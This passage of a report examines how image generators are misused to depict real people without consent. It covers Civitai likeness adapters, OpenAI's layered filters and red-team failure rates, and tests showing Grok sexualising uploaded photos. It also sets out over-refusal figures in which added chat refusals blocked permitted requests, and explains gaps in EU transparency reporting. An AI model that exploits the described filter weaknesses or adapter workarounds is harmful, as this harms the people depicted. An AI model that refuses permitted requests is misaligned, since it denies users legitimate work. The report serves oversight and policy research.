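Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, surveyed the same site using different labels. They collected the records of 221,304 Civitai adapters available in January 2025 and found that 33,804 (15.27%) carried a "person of interest" flag, which marks models of real people. The two totals must largely cover the same files, so adding them would count many models twice, but their closeness suggests that about 34,000 is the right order of magnitude.

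To find out who the models depicted, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the file names and asked three language models to identify each person. They kept a result only if at least two agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on gender. After they merged duplicates, 8,243 people remained. Actors were the largest group for both sexes, and adult performers came second among the women. The method can identify only people with a public record, so it would have missed an adapter depicting Daniel.

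Neither count measures how many abusive pictures people made. Hawkins and colleagues deliberately generated no images, and someone who downloads a model may use it once, hundreds of times or never. The counts also exclude models people keep private or share in closed groups, where the worst cases are more likely to be. About 14% of the "Celebrity" models were also tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but creators had a reason to hide a purpose the site prohibited.

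### Civitai's ban and the surviving copies

In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to recreate real people. The rule now covers the model itself as well as the pictures on its page, so acceptable sample images no longer keep such a model on the site. Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai said it made the change mainly to comply with regulation. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also mentions pressure from payment processors, which can hurt a site much faster than legal action can.

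The ban didn't affect copies that people had already downloaded. Kamachee and colleagues describe an organised effort to save more than 5,000 of the banned models and upload them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy clearly prohibited sexual content made without consent, yet some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. Another website archives Civitai's models to escape moderation.

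If those 5,000 models came from the roughly 34,000 on Civitai, about one in seven reappeared on Hugging Face. Some of the rest may have moved to private channels, but someone browsing casually would have found far fewer. Civitai had shown earlier that it could enforce a rule it took seriously. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site made for photorealistic depictions of children, which it strictly prohibited.

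It's harder to tell how well the hosts enforce their rules now. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with abusive models and found more than 29,000 results. They caution that a match isn't proof of abuse, and one of the terms was "realistic", which could also describe harmless models.

### How much company choices matter

Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers foreseeably contribute to abuse if they train a capable video model without effectively filtering out sexual content, add too few safeguards and then release it openly. Hosts that don't actively look for abusive models make the problem worse. The researchers begin with image models. OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 behind its own filters in 2022, and they know of no large-scale use of it for non-consensual intimate imagery. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion that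 August with a filter that users could switch off, and variants of the model became leading tools for making such images.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 provides their best evidence, because Stability AI removed adult content from the model's training data. On Civitai, three sexual search terms returned 128 images for version 2, compared with at least 179,345 for version 1. These totals exaggerate the effect of filtering, since few people built anything on version 2. A fairer measure is the number of sexual variants for every 100 others, which was about 20 for version 2 and 49 for version 1. The difference is still large, but other changes to the model may explain part of it.

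The researchers then looked at ten popular families of open-weight video models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the sexual model results on Civitai and the archive site, but 41% of the other results. The researchers counted all sexual content, including videos of invented people, so the figures are only indirect evidence about real people's likenesses. Alibaba had reported in a single sentence that it filtered its training data. Outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users trained the model to get around it.

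The researchers argue that one careful company can still make a difference even though people can switch to a less careful competitor's model, because inconvenience deters people, especially the many offenders who are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined pirates could still find it. The argument is persuasive for a schoolboy acting on impulse, but much less so for someone who has already saved models. Some laws, including the European ban on nudification tools, now put similar pressure directly on developers.

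Black Forest Labs argues that releasing models openly supports research and competition, and lets small firms build tools that the developer did not anticipate. It also presents itself as the only European or American lab still releasing leading open-weight image models, in competition with China's largest technology firms. A downloaded model also has a privacy benefit, since a family can edit its photographs without sending them to a company. Kamachee and colleagues accept much of this and don't propose banning open-weight models. They also acknowledge that some precautions, such as releasing a model in stages, are harder for small developers and academics.

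These benefits are good reasons to release models openly, but they don't justify skipping the safeguards. Black Forest Labs seems to agree, since before releasing FLUX.2 it filtered sexual material from the training data and trained the models further to resist abusive requests. It also hired the testing firm Cinder to try about 3,800 prompts on Black Forest Labs' models and competitors'. Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, and that Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 performed worst. The company paid for the comparison and had an interest in the result, but it disclosed the test's main limitation, that it couldn't measure how well the safeguards withstand fine-tuning or adapters.

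That is a serious gap, because 80% of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai were LoRA adapters. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make harmful modification harder. This is plausible, but the prompts can't measure by how much. Kamachee and colleagues found that none of the ten video developers reported testing for sexual content after fine-tuning either.

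## Tests of whether the rules are applied

A developer that runs an image model on its own servers can check every request and measure how often the checks fail. OpenAI has published such measurements for image models it released in March 2025, April 2026 and September 2026. The measurements give a fair idea of how its filters handle hostile requests in general, but very little idea of how well the filters protect someone like Daniel.

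### From request to finished picture

Suppose the colleague uploads Daniel's photograph to ChatGPT and asks for a realistic picture of him lying drunk under his desk. In its card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes several checks that the request has to pass:

1. Before any picture exists, a language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies. If it finds a violation, the request never reaches the image model.
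2. A second model, trained to reason about policies and users' intentions, examines the text and the uploaded photograph. The system also considers the two together, because an ordinary photograph can be the starting point for a malicious edit.
3. The second model then inspects the finished picture and can withhold it before the user sees it.

Image models are unpredictable, so it is important to check the finished picture as well as the request. Someone might ask for a picture of a real person at an office party and get one that shows them slumped over a table. A check on the request would be very unlikely to catch this.

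None of these checks can establish whether Daniel agreed to the picture. They also miss bullying that only the intended recipient would recognise, a risk OpenAI acknowledged when it launched its 2025 generator. A filter would not flag a picture of Daniel with a laptop under his coat, but colleagues who had heard the rumour about stolen laptops would understand what it implied. For such cases, OpenAI let people report abuse through its help centre.

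### How to count failures

To test its checks, a developer sends the system requests designed to produce pictures that break its policy, and counts these "violating" images. It can then calculate several rates:

- Detection rate = violating images caught ÷ all violating images generated
- Miss rate = violating images missed ÷ all violating images generated
- Unsafe-output rate = violating images shown to the user ÷ all test requests
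- Over-refusal rate = allowed requests refused ÷ all allowed requests

The miss rate and the unsafe-output rate count the same failures but divide them by different totals. If each request produces one image, the two are related as follows:

Unsafe-output rate = share of requests that produce a violating image × miss rate

A developer can lower its unsafe-output rate by improving its filters or by training the model to produce fewer violating images. Over-refusal needs a separate test with requests that the policy allows, because a product that refused every request would have an unsafe-output rate of zero.

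### The April 2026 results

To test ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce violations of all kinds, from violence to sexual content. It generated the pictures and had an automated grader judge each one ten times, counting a picture as violating if the judgements agreed. It then checked which of the violating pictures its filters would have stopped. OpenAI ran the same test on the "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before drawing.

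| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the check on the prompt | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by the check on images | 598 | 357 |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 | 406 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Miss rate | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Unsafe-output rate | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In standard mode, 27 violating pictures got past both checks, which is 3.9% of the 685 violating pictures and 0.9% of the 3,112 prompts. OpenAI could accurately claim either that its filters caught 96% of violating pictures or that 99% of hostile prompts ended safely. The first figure is better for judging the filters, and the second for judging what a hostile user would get from the whole product.

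The thinking mode's results show why both figures are necessary. Its filters missed more than three times as large a share of the violating pictures as the standard mode's did, yet users would have seen slightly fewer violations per prompt. OpenAI had trained the thinking mode to turn hostile requests into harmless pictures, so the filters had fewer violations to catch, and those that remained were probably harder to recognise. The difference between 0.9% for the standard mode and 0.8% for the thinking mode is too small to be meaningful, because with only 27 failures the standard mode's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 1.3%. The thinking mode's total is larger because OpenAI reran the same prompts after the first run produced too few violating pictures to measure detection accurately, so it doesn't reflect a wider variety of requests.

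Together, the two checks also miss more violating pictures than the product of their miss rates would predict. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 violating pictures. The prompt check caught 60 of those (69%), compared with 77% of violating pictures overall. If the checks failed independently, about 20 pictures would have got past both. In fact 27 did, which suggests that some requests are hard for both checks to catch.

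The grader, an AI model that applies OpenAI's policies, may also miss violations. Any picture it wrongly passes isn't counted as violating, so a weakness shared by the grader and the filters would make the results look better than they are.

### The September 2026 results

OpenAI tested the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on a new set of hostile prompts.

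| Outcome of a hostile prompt | Images 2.0 | Flare | Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture | 75.2% | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| Violating picture shown | 1.64% | 1.41% | 1.09% |

Sunburst's unsafe-output rate was a third lower than its predecessor's, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in how often the two systems showed violating pictures, either overall or in any category. It used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only those where their results differ. There are few such prompts when failures are this rare.

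In the sexual category, for example, the unsafe-output rate fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 0.52% for Sunburst, but the difference could easily be luck if the sample was small. OpenAI gives no counts. The smallest sample that fits the percentages is 193 prompts, with four violating pictures from the old model and one from the new.

Both new models answered more hostile prompts with a safe picture, and the system blocked fewer of them. These two changes were also statistically significant. They are probably good for users, since someone who phrases a harmless idea badly gets a picture instead of a refusal, but they don't show that fewer violations reach users.

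The April and September figures can't be compared directly. Images 2.0's unsafe-output rate rose from 0.9% in April to 1.64% in September, most likely because the test had changed. OpenAI's newer model, Sunburst, had a lower rate than Images 2.0 when both were tested on the same prompts, but its 1.09% would look worse if compared with the April figure.

The September card doesn't state the number of prompts or which mode of Images 2.0 served as the baseline. It also counts blocked requests differently than OpenAI did in April, when a block counted only if the grader had found the picture violating. The September "blocked" group appears to include every hostile prompt the system stopped, even if the picture would have been harmless, so an outsider can't use it to calculate a detection rate comparable to April's. The September results cover only the models and safeguards OpenAI tested then,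 and it has since released the 2.6 models.

### Why likeness has no figure of its own

OpenAI divides the September results into nine categories, with no separate category for likeness. "Fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" fall under "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and requests based on images. Sunburst's unsafe-output rate for that category was 1.64%, which happens to match the overall rate for Images 2.0.

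The failure rate for real people could be much higher or lower than the rate for "Other" as a whole. The percentages for "Other" are consistent with 15 violating pictures from about 914 prompts. If 100 of those prompts were about real people, the failure rate for those 100 could be anywhere from zero to 15%.

Other likeness violations probably fall under other categories. A nude picture of Daniel presumably counts as sexual content, a fake photograph of the minister taking a bribe might count as political, and the picture of Daniel under his desk could count as abuse. Sunburst's rates for those categories were 0.52%, 0.35% and 1.69%, but each category also includes prompts that don't involve real people, so averaging the rates wouldn't produce a likeness rate.

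Even if the test had a separate category for likeness, it would miss the most ordinary violation of OpenAI's rules. A user who generates a picture of a colleague on a mountain without asking him breaks section 6 of the service terms, but neither the request nor the picture contains anything hostile. To identify the violation, a grader would have to know whether the colleague agreed. The test can therefore measure how well OpenAI blocks degrading or sexual pictures, but not how often users ignore its consent rule.

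### What happened to over-refusal

OpenAI did measure over-refusal in 2025. It tested the image generator with its filters alone, then with the chat model also able to refuse requests:

| Test requests | Unsafe outputs, before and after adding chat refusals | Over-refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Based on human testers' conversations | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Written by a machine | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
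| Modelled on real-world use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

Chat refusals reduced unsafe outputs on human testers' requests but more than doubled the rate of over-refusals (refusals of requests that OpenAI's policy allowed). The trade-off was largest for violent, abusive and hateful images, the section of the card where OpenAI discusses bullying with someone's likeness. On human testers' requests in that group, unsafe outputs fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, while over-refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, unsafe outputs fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and over-refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%.

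The real-world row has the highest rate of unsafe outputs and almost no over-refusals. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that filters are less likely to flag requests that resemble everyday ones.

Neither of OpenAI's 2026 image cards includes an over-refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that are refused. The share of safe pictures in the September test can't replace it, because every prompt in that test was adversarial. The omission matters for likeness because many legitimate uses resemble abuse. An overly strict filter might block a cartoon of a minister or a family's birthday picture, and the published results would look just as good.

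Anecdotes suggest that image products block harmless requests. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complains that the company's filters rejected a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Another calls the product unusable for legitimate swimwear advertising. Such complaints can show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because satisfied users rarely start threads.

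### What Google and SpaceX's AI division publish

Google's recent model cards for image models contain no comparable safety results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) covers the model that Google calls Nano Banana Pro. It lists several kinds of safety work, including automated evaluations and red teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to make the model break the rules, but it gives no results for any of them. The same is true of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026).

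The same cards report quality precisely. The June card rates models from several companies on skills such as editing characters and combining images of several people, with a margin of error for each score. Google could presumably report its safety results just as precisely, though it may worry that detailed failure rates would help abusers choose a target.

The image cards list six kinds of harmful content that Google's safety policies aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and unsound medical advice. Impersonation and likeness aren't on the list. Google introduces these categories as examples, so its teams may also test for likeness, but the cards don't mention such tests.

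Google does report some safety results, but they cover written answers, not pictures. The February image card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which compares the underlying text model with its predecessor, including changes of −3.1% for text safety and −10.4% for "unjustified refusals". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* also reports changes from an earlier model. Without the starting level, readers can't tell how often a model fails.

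SpaceX's AI division doesn't appear to have published a model card for Grok's image generator, but some outside checks may be coming. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that X and xAI had failed to obtain valid consent for using personal information to generate sexualised deepfakes. Both companies committed to quarterly reports and annual independent audits. The commissioner reserved judgement on whether these measures would work. The audits could be more informative than anything Google has released about images, if anyone publishes them.

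### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers can see what a product accepts and produces, but they usually can't tell which check allowed or blocked a request. Most of their tests are also small.

Muzychuk, Vysotska and colleagues, in *AI system behavior on images involving personal data and IP rights*, compared image systems from OpenAI, Artlist, OpenArt and Pixlr with the companies' written policies. They scored each company's policies on 21 criteria, seven of which concerned personal data, such as whether the company restricts uploads of people's photographs. On those seven, OpenAI scored 0.79 out of 1, Artlist and OpenArt 0.71, and Pixlr 0.29.

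The researchers then uploaded nine registered EU trademarks showing men, women or children. They asked each system to redraw every trademark with slight changes and, separately, to create a different image inspired by it. The 72 attempts produced 71 pictures and one refusal, from OpenAI, so none of the four systems had a general block on uploaded pictures of people.

The researchers also used software to compare the content of the images, and found that companies with more detailed policies tended to have pictures closer to the original (correlation above 0.90). That result depends heavily on Pixlr, which had by far the least detailed policies and the least similar pictures. Among the other three, OpenAI had the most detailed policies but the lowest average similarity. Four companies are too few to support a general conclusion.

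The study is also an indirect test of likeness rules. The similarity score measures an image's general content, so a drawing of a different bearded man in the same hat could score well. The people in the trademarks had presumably agreed to appear in them, and neither instruction asked for anything degrading, so a company could reasonably accept all 72 requests.

A Reuters test comes closer to Daniel's situation. *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions* reports that nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves to Grok in January 2026 and asked it to change them. They told it that the people shown hadn't given permission or were particularly vulnerable. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and for 29 of 43 (67%) later that month.

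This was a good design because the reporters could test how Grok treated real people without harming anyone else. But the sample was small, and the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. This seems to be the Reuters test that the British press cited in October. If so, its results apply to Grok in January, not in the autumn.

The misinformation monitor NewsGuard tested image generators on politicians in February 2026. According to Geo News' *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds', says study*, it asked three leading generators for pictures of the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with five politicians, including Donald Trump, Benjamin Netanyahu and Emmanuel Macron. Grok Imagine, the image and video tool from SpaceX's AI division, made convincing fakes of all five. Five politicians in one type of scene can't give a reliable failure rate, but the scene was well chosen because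 social media users were already spreading such fakes, which could seriously damage a reputation. SpaceXSI's policy of August 2026 prohibits portraying people in a false light, so repeating the test now would show whether that clause has any effect on the product.

A later Brennan Center study compared how the same companies handle text and images. AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them* reports that major chatbots rejected false election claims, while the same companies' image generators produced fake evidence for them. AInauten cautions that the study's method and scope still need checking, so the study is better used as a reason to test image tools separately than as a measure of how often they fail.

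The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) tested Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Image Creator with 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election. The four tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. Verdict reports that Midjourney had the worst result, failing in 65% of its runs, while ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every prompt about candidates. The companies have since replaced the models tested.

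### Vague rules, weak filters and product choices

When a product makes a picture that its developer's policy seems to prohibit, the cause may be a vague rule, a weak filter or a deliberate decision to allow the picture. The developer can rewrite a vague rule or improve a weak filter, but if it chose to allow the picture, critics have to argue against that choice.

A rule is too vague if careful reviewers reading the written policy would disagree about whether it allows a picture. Google's treatment of politicians is a likely example. The Verge's test of Nano Banana Pro, reproduced in *Googles nano banana pro generates excellent conspiracy fuel*, describes content involving figures such as the president as prohibited, but notes that Google has no official list of banned content. Google's general policy doesn't prohibit such pictures, and Gemini drew both Biden and Trump in the Tow Center's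 protest test. Someone who gets a realistic picture of the president from Gemini therefore can't tell whether a filter has failed.

A weak filter is the better explanation when a developer has clearly announced that it will block something and the product still makes it. The Reuters results for late January partly fit, because X had already announced its block on revealing clothing. But if the reporters used Grok's separate app, which the block didn't cover, some of the results may reflect a decision not to block such images there. IBTimes UK reports that researchers told WIRED the filters added since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that some users complained about the stricter moderation.

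Other results come from decisions that companies made openly. ChatGPT blocked every prompt about candidates in 2024 but drew about half of the public figures in the Tow Center's 2025 test. OpenAI had lifted its general ban on public figures in between, so the filters hadn't necessarily become worse. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) describes a "Spicy" setting that xAI offered in Grok Imagine. Product choices can also be cautious. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) reports that Google's video model can change what people say in an existing video, but Google is holding this feature back while it works out how to offer it responsibly.

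To test a filter fairly, an auditor has to know which rule it is supposed to apply. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a set of tests for image filters, supplies the rule. Under a policy for stock photographs, the filter should block any recognisable celebrity. Under a policy for protecting brands, it should allow celebrity portraits and block logos. A filter that blocks the celebrity under both policies may be good at recognising faces, but it isn't following the policy it was given. An auditor of Gemini or Grok has only the public policy, which may differ from the instructions inside the product.

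It is also hard to tell whether violating pictures result from weak filters or a product choice, because a developer decides how strict its filters should be. In 2025, OpenAI could have removed the chat model's refusals, which would have prevented many unjustified refusals but let through more unsafe pictures. An outsider who saw only the extra unsafe pictures might have blamed bad engineering. Over-refusal figures would help distinguish the two explanations when a product shows many violating pictures. If it also blocks many allowed ones, its filters are bad at telling them apart, but if it refuses almost nothing, its developer has probably chosen a lenient setting.

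## What companies report and what outsiders would need

A test measures how a product handles the requests the tester chose. To judge how well the rules protect someone like Daniel, outsiders would also need to know what users ask for, how often the product fulfills requests that break the rules, and what happens when somebody complains. Several developers publish enforcement figures, but the most prominent numbers mostly cover child abuse, banned accounts and government requests.

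### What the companies count

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page covers January to June 2026. In that period, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, which the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs for suspected child sexual exploitation. Governments made 146 requests for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other account data and 28 emergency requests. The page has no figures for bans, impersonation, depictions of real adults or opt-outs.

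Anthropic (2026) gives more detail on its enforcement over the same period. It banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. It also sent NCMEC 15,079 reports, of which 12,614 (about 84%) came from matching uploaded files against known abuse images and so concerned existing material rather than model output. OpenAI's page doesn't split its total this way, so readers can't tell how many of its reports involve generated pictures. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its bans were for impersonation. It publishes separate threat intelligence reports, but case studies can't show how common an abuse is.

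SpaceX's AI division, writing as xAI (2026), told US Senator Chuck Grassley that it had sent NCMEC over 135,000 reports in 2025 and already over 127,000 in 2026. A high count can reflect diligence, heavy abuse or both, and doesn't guarantee useful reports. Grassley wrote that millions of the reports NCMEC receives from companies lack critical data, which can leave police unable to act on them.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires Google, Meta and X to publish reports on their social networks. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers the reports of eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported about 172 million actions against breaches of its terms that it had found itself, and YouTube about 30 million, not counting advertisements. These figures cover the moderation of posts, so a picture made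 with Gemini would be counted in YouTube's figures only if somebody posted it on YouTube.

A voice company such as ElevenLabs would need to count attempts to clone blocked voices, failed speaker checks and complaints about unauthorised clones. Outsiders would learn much more about the misuse of likeness from these counts than from a total of banned accounts.

### Zero, blank and missing

Outsiders can check a company's report that it received zero opt-outs, but if the company reports nothing, they can't tell whether it received none, received thousands or never counted them.

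OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* helpfully explains that a zero means a field applies but nothing happened, while a blank means the field doesn't apply. It also states that OpenAI received no orders from EU governments in 2025 to act against illegal content or provide information, so the zero for those orders is an actual count. OpenAI's main transparency page gives no opt-out figure and doesn't explain why.

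People who reuse the data can easily miss this difference. Maynard's dashboard combines the EU reports of 33 services but treats empty cells as "zero or not applicable", so someone comparing deepfake removals could mistake a company that didn't count them for one that had none.

Platforms must also send the EU a record of each moderation decision for a public database, and these records should roughly match their reports. But Trujillo and colleagues found that X reported 388,095 actions following notices of illegal content and had no records labelled that way in the database. Someone who checked only the database could have concluded that X acted on none of those notices.

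The database's "synthetic media" label does not give a credible count of the deepfakes that X or TikTok acted on. X applied the label to almost all of its roughly 218,000 records, probably wrongly. TikTok never used it, although it presumably removed some AI videos. X also recorded practically all of its cases as handled without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

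### What the EU form asks about likeness

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a common form that companies have had to use for these reports since July 2025. The form has rows for intimate images shared without consent, deepfakes that use someone's features without consent, and "impersonation or account hijacking". Separate rows cover intimate images and deepfakes used against women. Services that host users' content report the notices they received in each category and the median time they took to act. The form also covers appeals, reversed decisions and the error rates of automated filters.

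OpenAI and Anthropic have completed the form, so those spreadsheets are a better starting point for finding their figures on likeness than the companies' main transparency pages.

Even a fully completed form would leave gaps. The deepfake rows cover sharing, so they miss pictures that were made but never shared. The impersonation row counts impersonations like the fake Daniel together with stolen passwords. No standard row covers opt-outs or separates public figures from private people. OpenAI also sorts notices by the category the complainant chose, even when its reviewers later find a different violation, so its count of deepfake notices doesn't show how many deepfakes the reviewers found.

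The median time to act can be especially misleading, because companies may leave out all the notices they reject. Suppose a service receives 100 notices about deepfakes, removes ten pictures within two hours and rejects the other 90 notices after a month. It could report a median of two hours or less.

In a small test in September 2025, researchers sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful ChatGPT answers about self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI had replied to one of them after two weeks, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test didn't involve likeness, and OpenAI may have acted on some reports without replying. But the same silence would be hard to bear for someone who had reported a nude picture of themselves and was waiting for news.

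### Why a standalone image generator may escape

The Digital Services Act covers services that carry, store or index information for other people. Social networks clearly qualify, because they store what users post and show it to the public. An app that generates a picture and shows it only to the person who asked for it is harder to classify, because it publishes nothing and the picture comes from a model rather than a user.

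If the colleague posts his picture of Daniel drunk under the desk on Instagram and Meta removes it, Meta must send a record to the EU database and count the removal in its report. If he makes the picture in a standalone app and shows it to people in the office on his phone, probably nobody has to report anything.

The Act also exempts small companies from these reports unless they run a very large platform. A company counts as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A three-person company running an undressing app could easily qualify, although the EU's new ban on such tools still applies to it.

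The Act applies only partly to developers with broader products. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, and Anthropic notes that the form is "not always suitable" for such a service. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search feature, custom versions of ChatGPT, a developer forum and the first version of Sora. It does not list the Sora 2 app, where the disputes over Bryan Cranston and Martin Luther King Jr. arose. OpenAI gives no reason in its cover letter, but the report covers only activity in the EU.

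On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page lists about 185.6 million monthly users for ChatGPT search over the six months to 30 September. By January 2027, OpenAI must meet the category's additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, undergoing independent audits and reporting every six months instead of once a year.

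It is unclear how far these duties apply to image generation. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation is based on search, while many ChatGPT conversations don't search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI's risk assessment would then have to cover. Editing Daniel's photograph normally involves no search, so his protection under the new duties may depend on this argument. The Commission should settle the question early, because companies can interpret the duty narrowly, as Vergnolle found X did with Grok.

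### What regulators and researchers can demand

The Commission can demand information that companies don't publish. According to IT-Online, the Commission sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, including about antisemitic posts, more than three months before the undressing scandal. It can also order a company to preserve documents, as it did with X in January. The answers and documents go to the regulator, which helps an investigation, but the public doesn't learn from them how often Grok undressed people.

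From January, researchers approved under the Act will be able to request OpenAI data for studies of systemic risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that other researchers, including those at non-profits, will have a right to data already publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That right is of little use for studying pictures made in private chats. The Grok scandal is unusually well measured because users made their requests in public posts. AI Forensics analysed about 50,000 of them, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore*. Nobody outside Google or OpenAI could do the same for private requests to Gemini or ChatGPT.

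Researchers may also fail to get data they have a right to access. X was fined €120 million partly for giving researchers insufficient data, and Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research into sexualized images by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

In Britain, Ofcom can require services covered by the Online Safety Act to provide information and can commission an outside expert to report on them. It can also make certain large or high-risk services publish transparency reports and decide what those reports must contain, so it could ask for likeness figures without a new law. Some standalone chatbots fall outside the Act, but OpenAI tells British users of ChatGPT how to complain if they think it isn't meeting its obligations under the Act.

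### Why counts need a denominator

A count of harmful pictures means little without the number of pictures made and the share of requests that were hostile. The three are related as follows:

Harmful images = images requested × share of requests that are hostile × share of hostile requests that succeed

Suppose a service receives a billion requests a month, each for one image, and the success rate is the 1.64% that OpenAI measured for Images 2.0 in its September test.

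| Hostile requests | Number a month | Harmful images at 1.64% |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1 million | 16,400 |
| One in a hundred | 10 million | 164,000 |

The filter works equally well in both rows, but ten times as many harmful images get through in the second. Published tests can't show which row is closer to the truth, because the testers choose how many hostile prompts to send. OpenAI warns that its test doesn't represent how often such prompts arise in real use. The 1.64% also covers every kind of violation, so neither total is an estimate of harm to real people's likenesses.

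A service can produce more harmful images even if its filter improves. If the success rate of hostile requests fell to 1.09%, the result for OpenAI's newer Sunburst model, but such requests doubled from one to two per thousand, the service would produce 21,800 harmful images a month instead of 16,400.

The denominator also affects how alarming a figure sounds. The 16,400 images are about one in 61,000 of everything the service makes, so a company could truthfully call them vanishingly rare, while a campaigner could truthfully say there are more than 500 a day. A useful report would give both the count and the rate.

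Accuracy rates can mislead for a similar reason. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for its automated moderation of users' content but a recall, the share of violations detected, of only 0.15%. When nearly all content is harmless, a filter can miss almost every violation and still be highly accurate. YouTube's recall figure is so low that it may reflect an unusual definition or a mistake, but readers could not have detected a problem from the accuracy rate alone.

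### More abuse or better detection

Bans have the same weakness as counts of harmful images. Suppose 10,000 people used a service to make abusive pictures last year, and the company caught 20% of them. This year it reports twice as many bans:

| Hypothetical case | Abusers | Share caught | Bans | Abusers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| This year, more abuse | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 | 16,000 |
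| This year, better detection | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The company would report 4,000 bans in either case, although twice as many abusers escape in one and a quarter fewer in the other. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to check a random sample of accounts it hadn't flagged.

Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. A year later the figure was 11.4 million, more than sixteen times as many. Abuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or bans may have risen with the number of users. Anthropic also seems to have widened what it counts. In 2025 it described bans for breaking its usage policy, whereas the 2026 page also mentions its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Some of the increase could therefore be people who signed up from an unsupported country and harmed nobody.

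Appeals give some indication of how often Anthropic bans users by mistake. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4%. In the first half of 2026, the figure was nearly 11%. Anthropic may have become less accurate in banning users or more willing to admit errors. Appeals can't show how many other users were wrongly banned, since people who lose a free account often won't bother to appeal.

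### A minimum useful report

Outsiders don't need to see anyone's pictures or prompts to judge how well a developer applies its likeness rules. Seven sets of figures, published every six months alongside the total number of requests, would answer most of the policy questions:

| Figure | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Requests and blocks, by type of depiction | Which uses need stricter consent checks? |
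| Missed violations, estimated from random samples | Do the filters work on real requests? |
| Wrongful refusals | Do the rules block satire and family pictures? |
| Complaints by people depicted, received and upheld | Can someone who isn't a customer get help? |
| Time to removal, including complaints still open | Is a 48-hour deadline realistic, and do companies meet it? |
| Opt-outs received and honoured | Can an opt-out replace consent? |
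| All of the above for public figures and private people separately | Does protection depend on fame? |

A developer's report should at least distinguish sexual, degrading and deceptive depictions from one another, and edits of uploaded photographs from pictures generated from a typed name. A voice company would separate cloned voices from those made from a description. If most sexual requests involve uploaded photographs, for example, a developer should tighten its checks on uploads before its checks on typed names.

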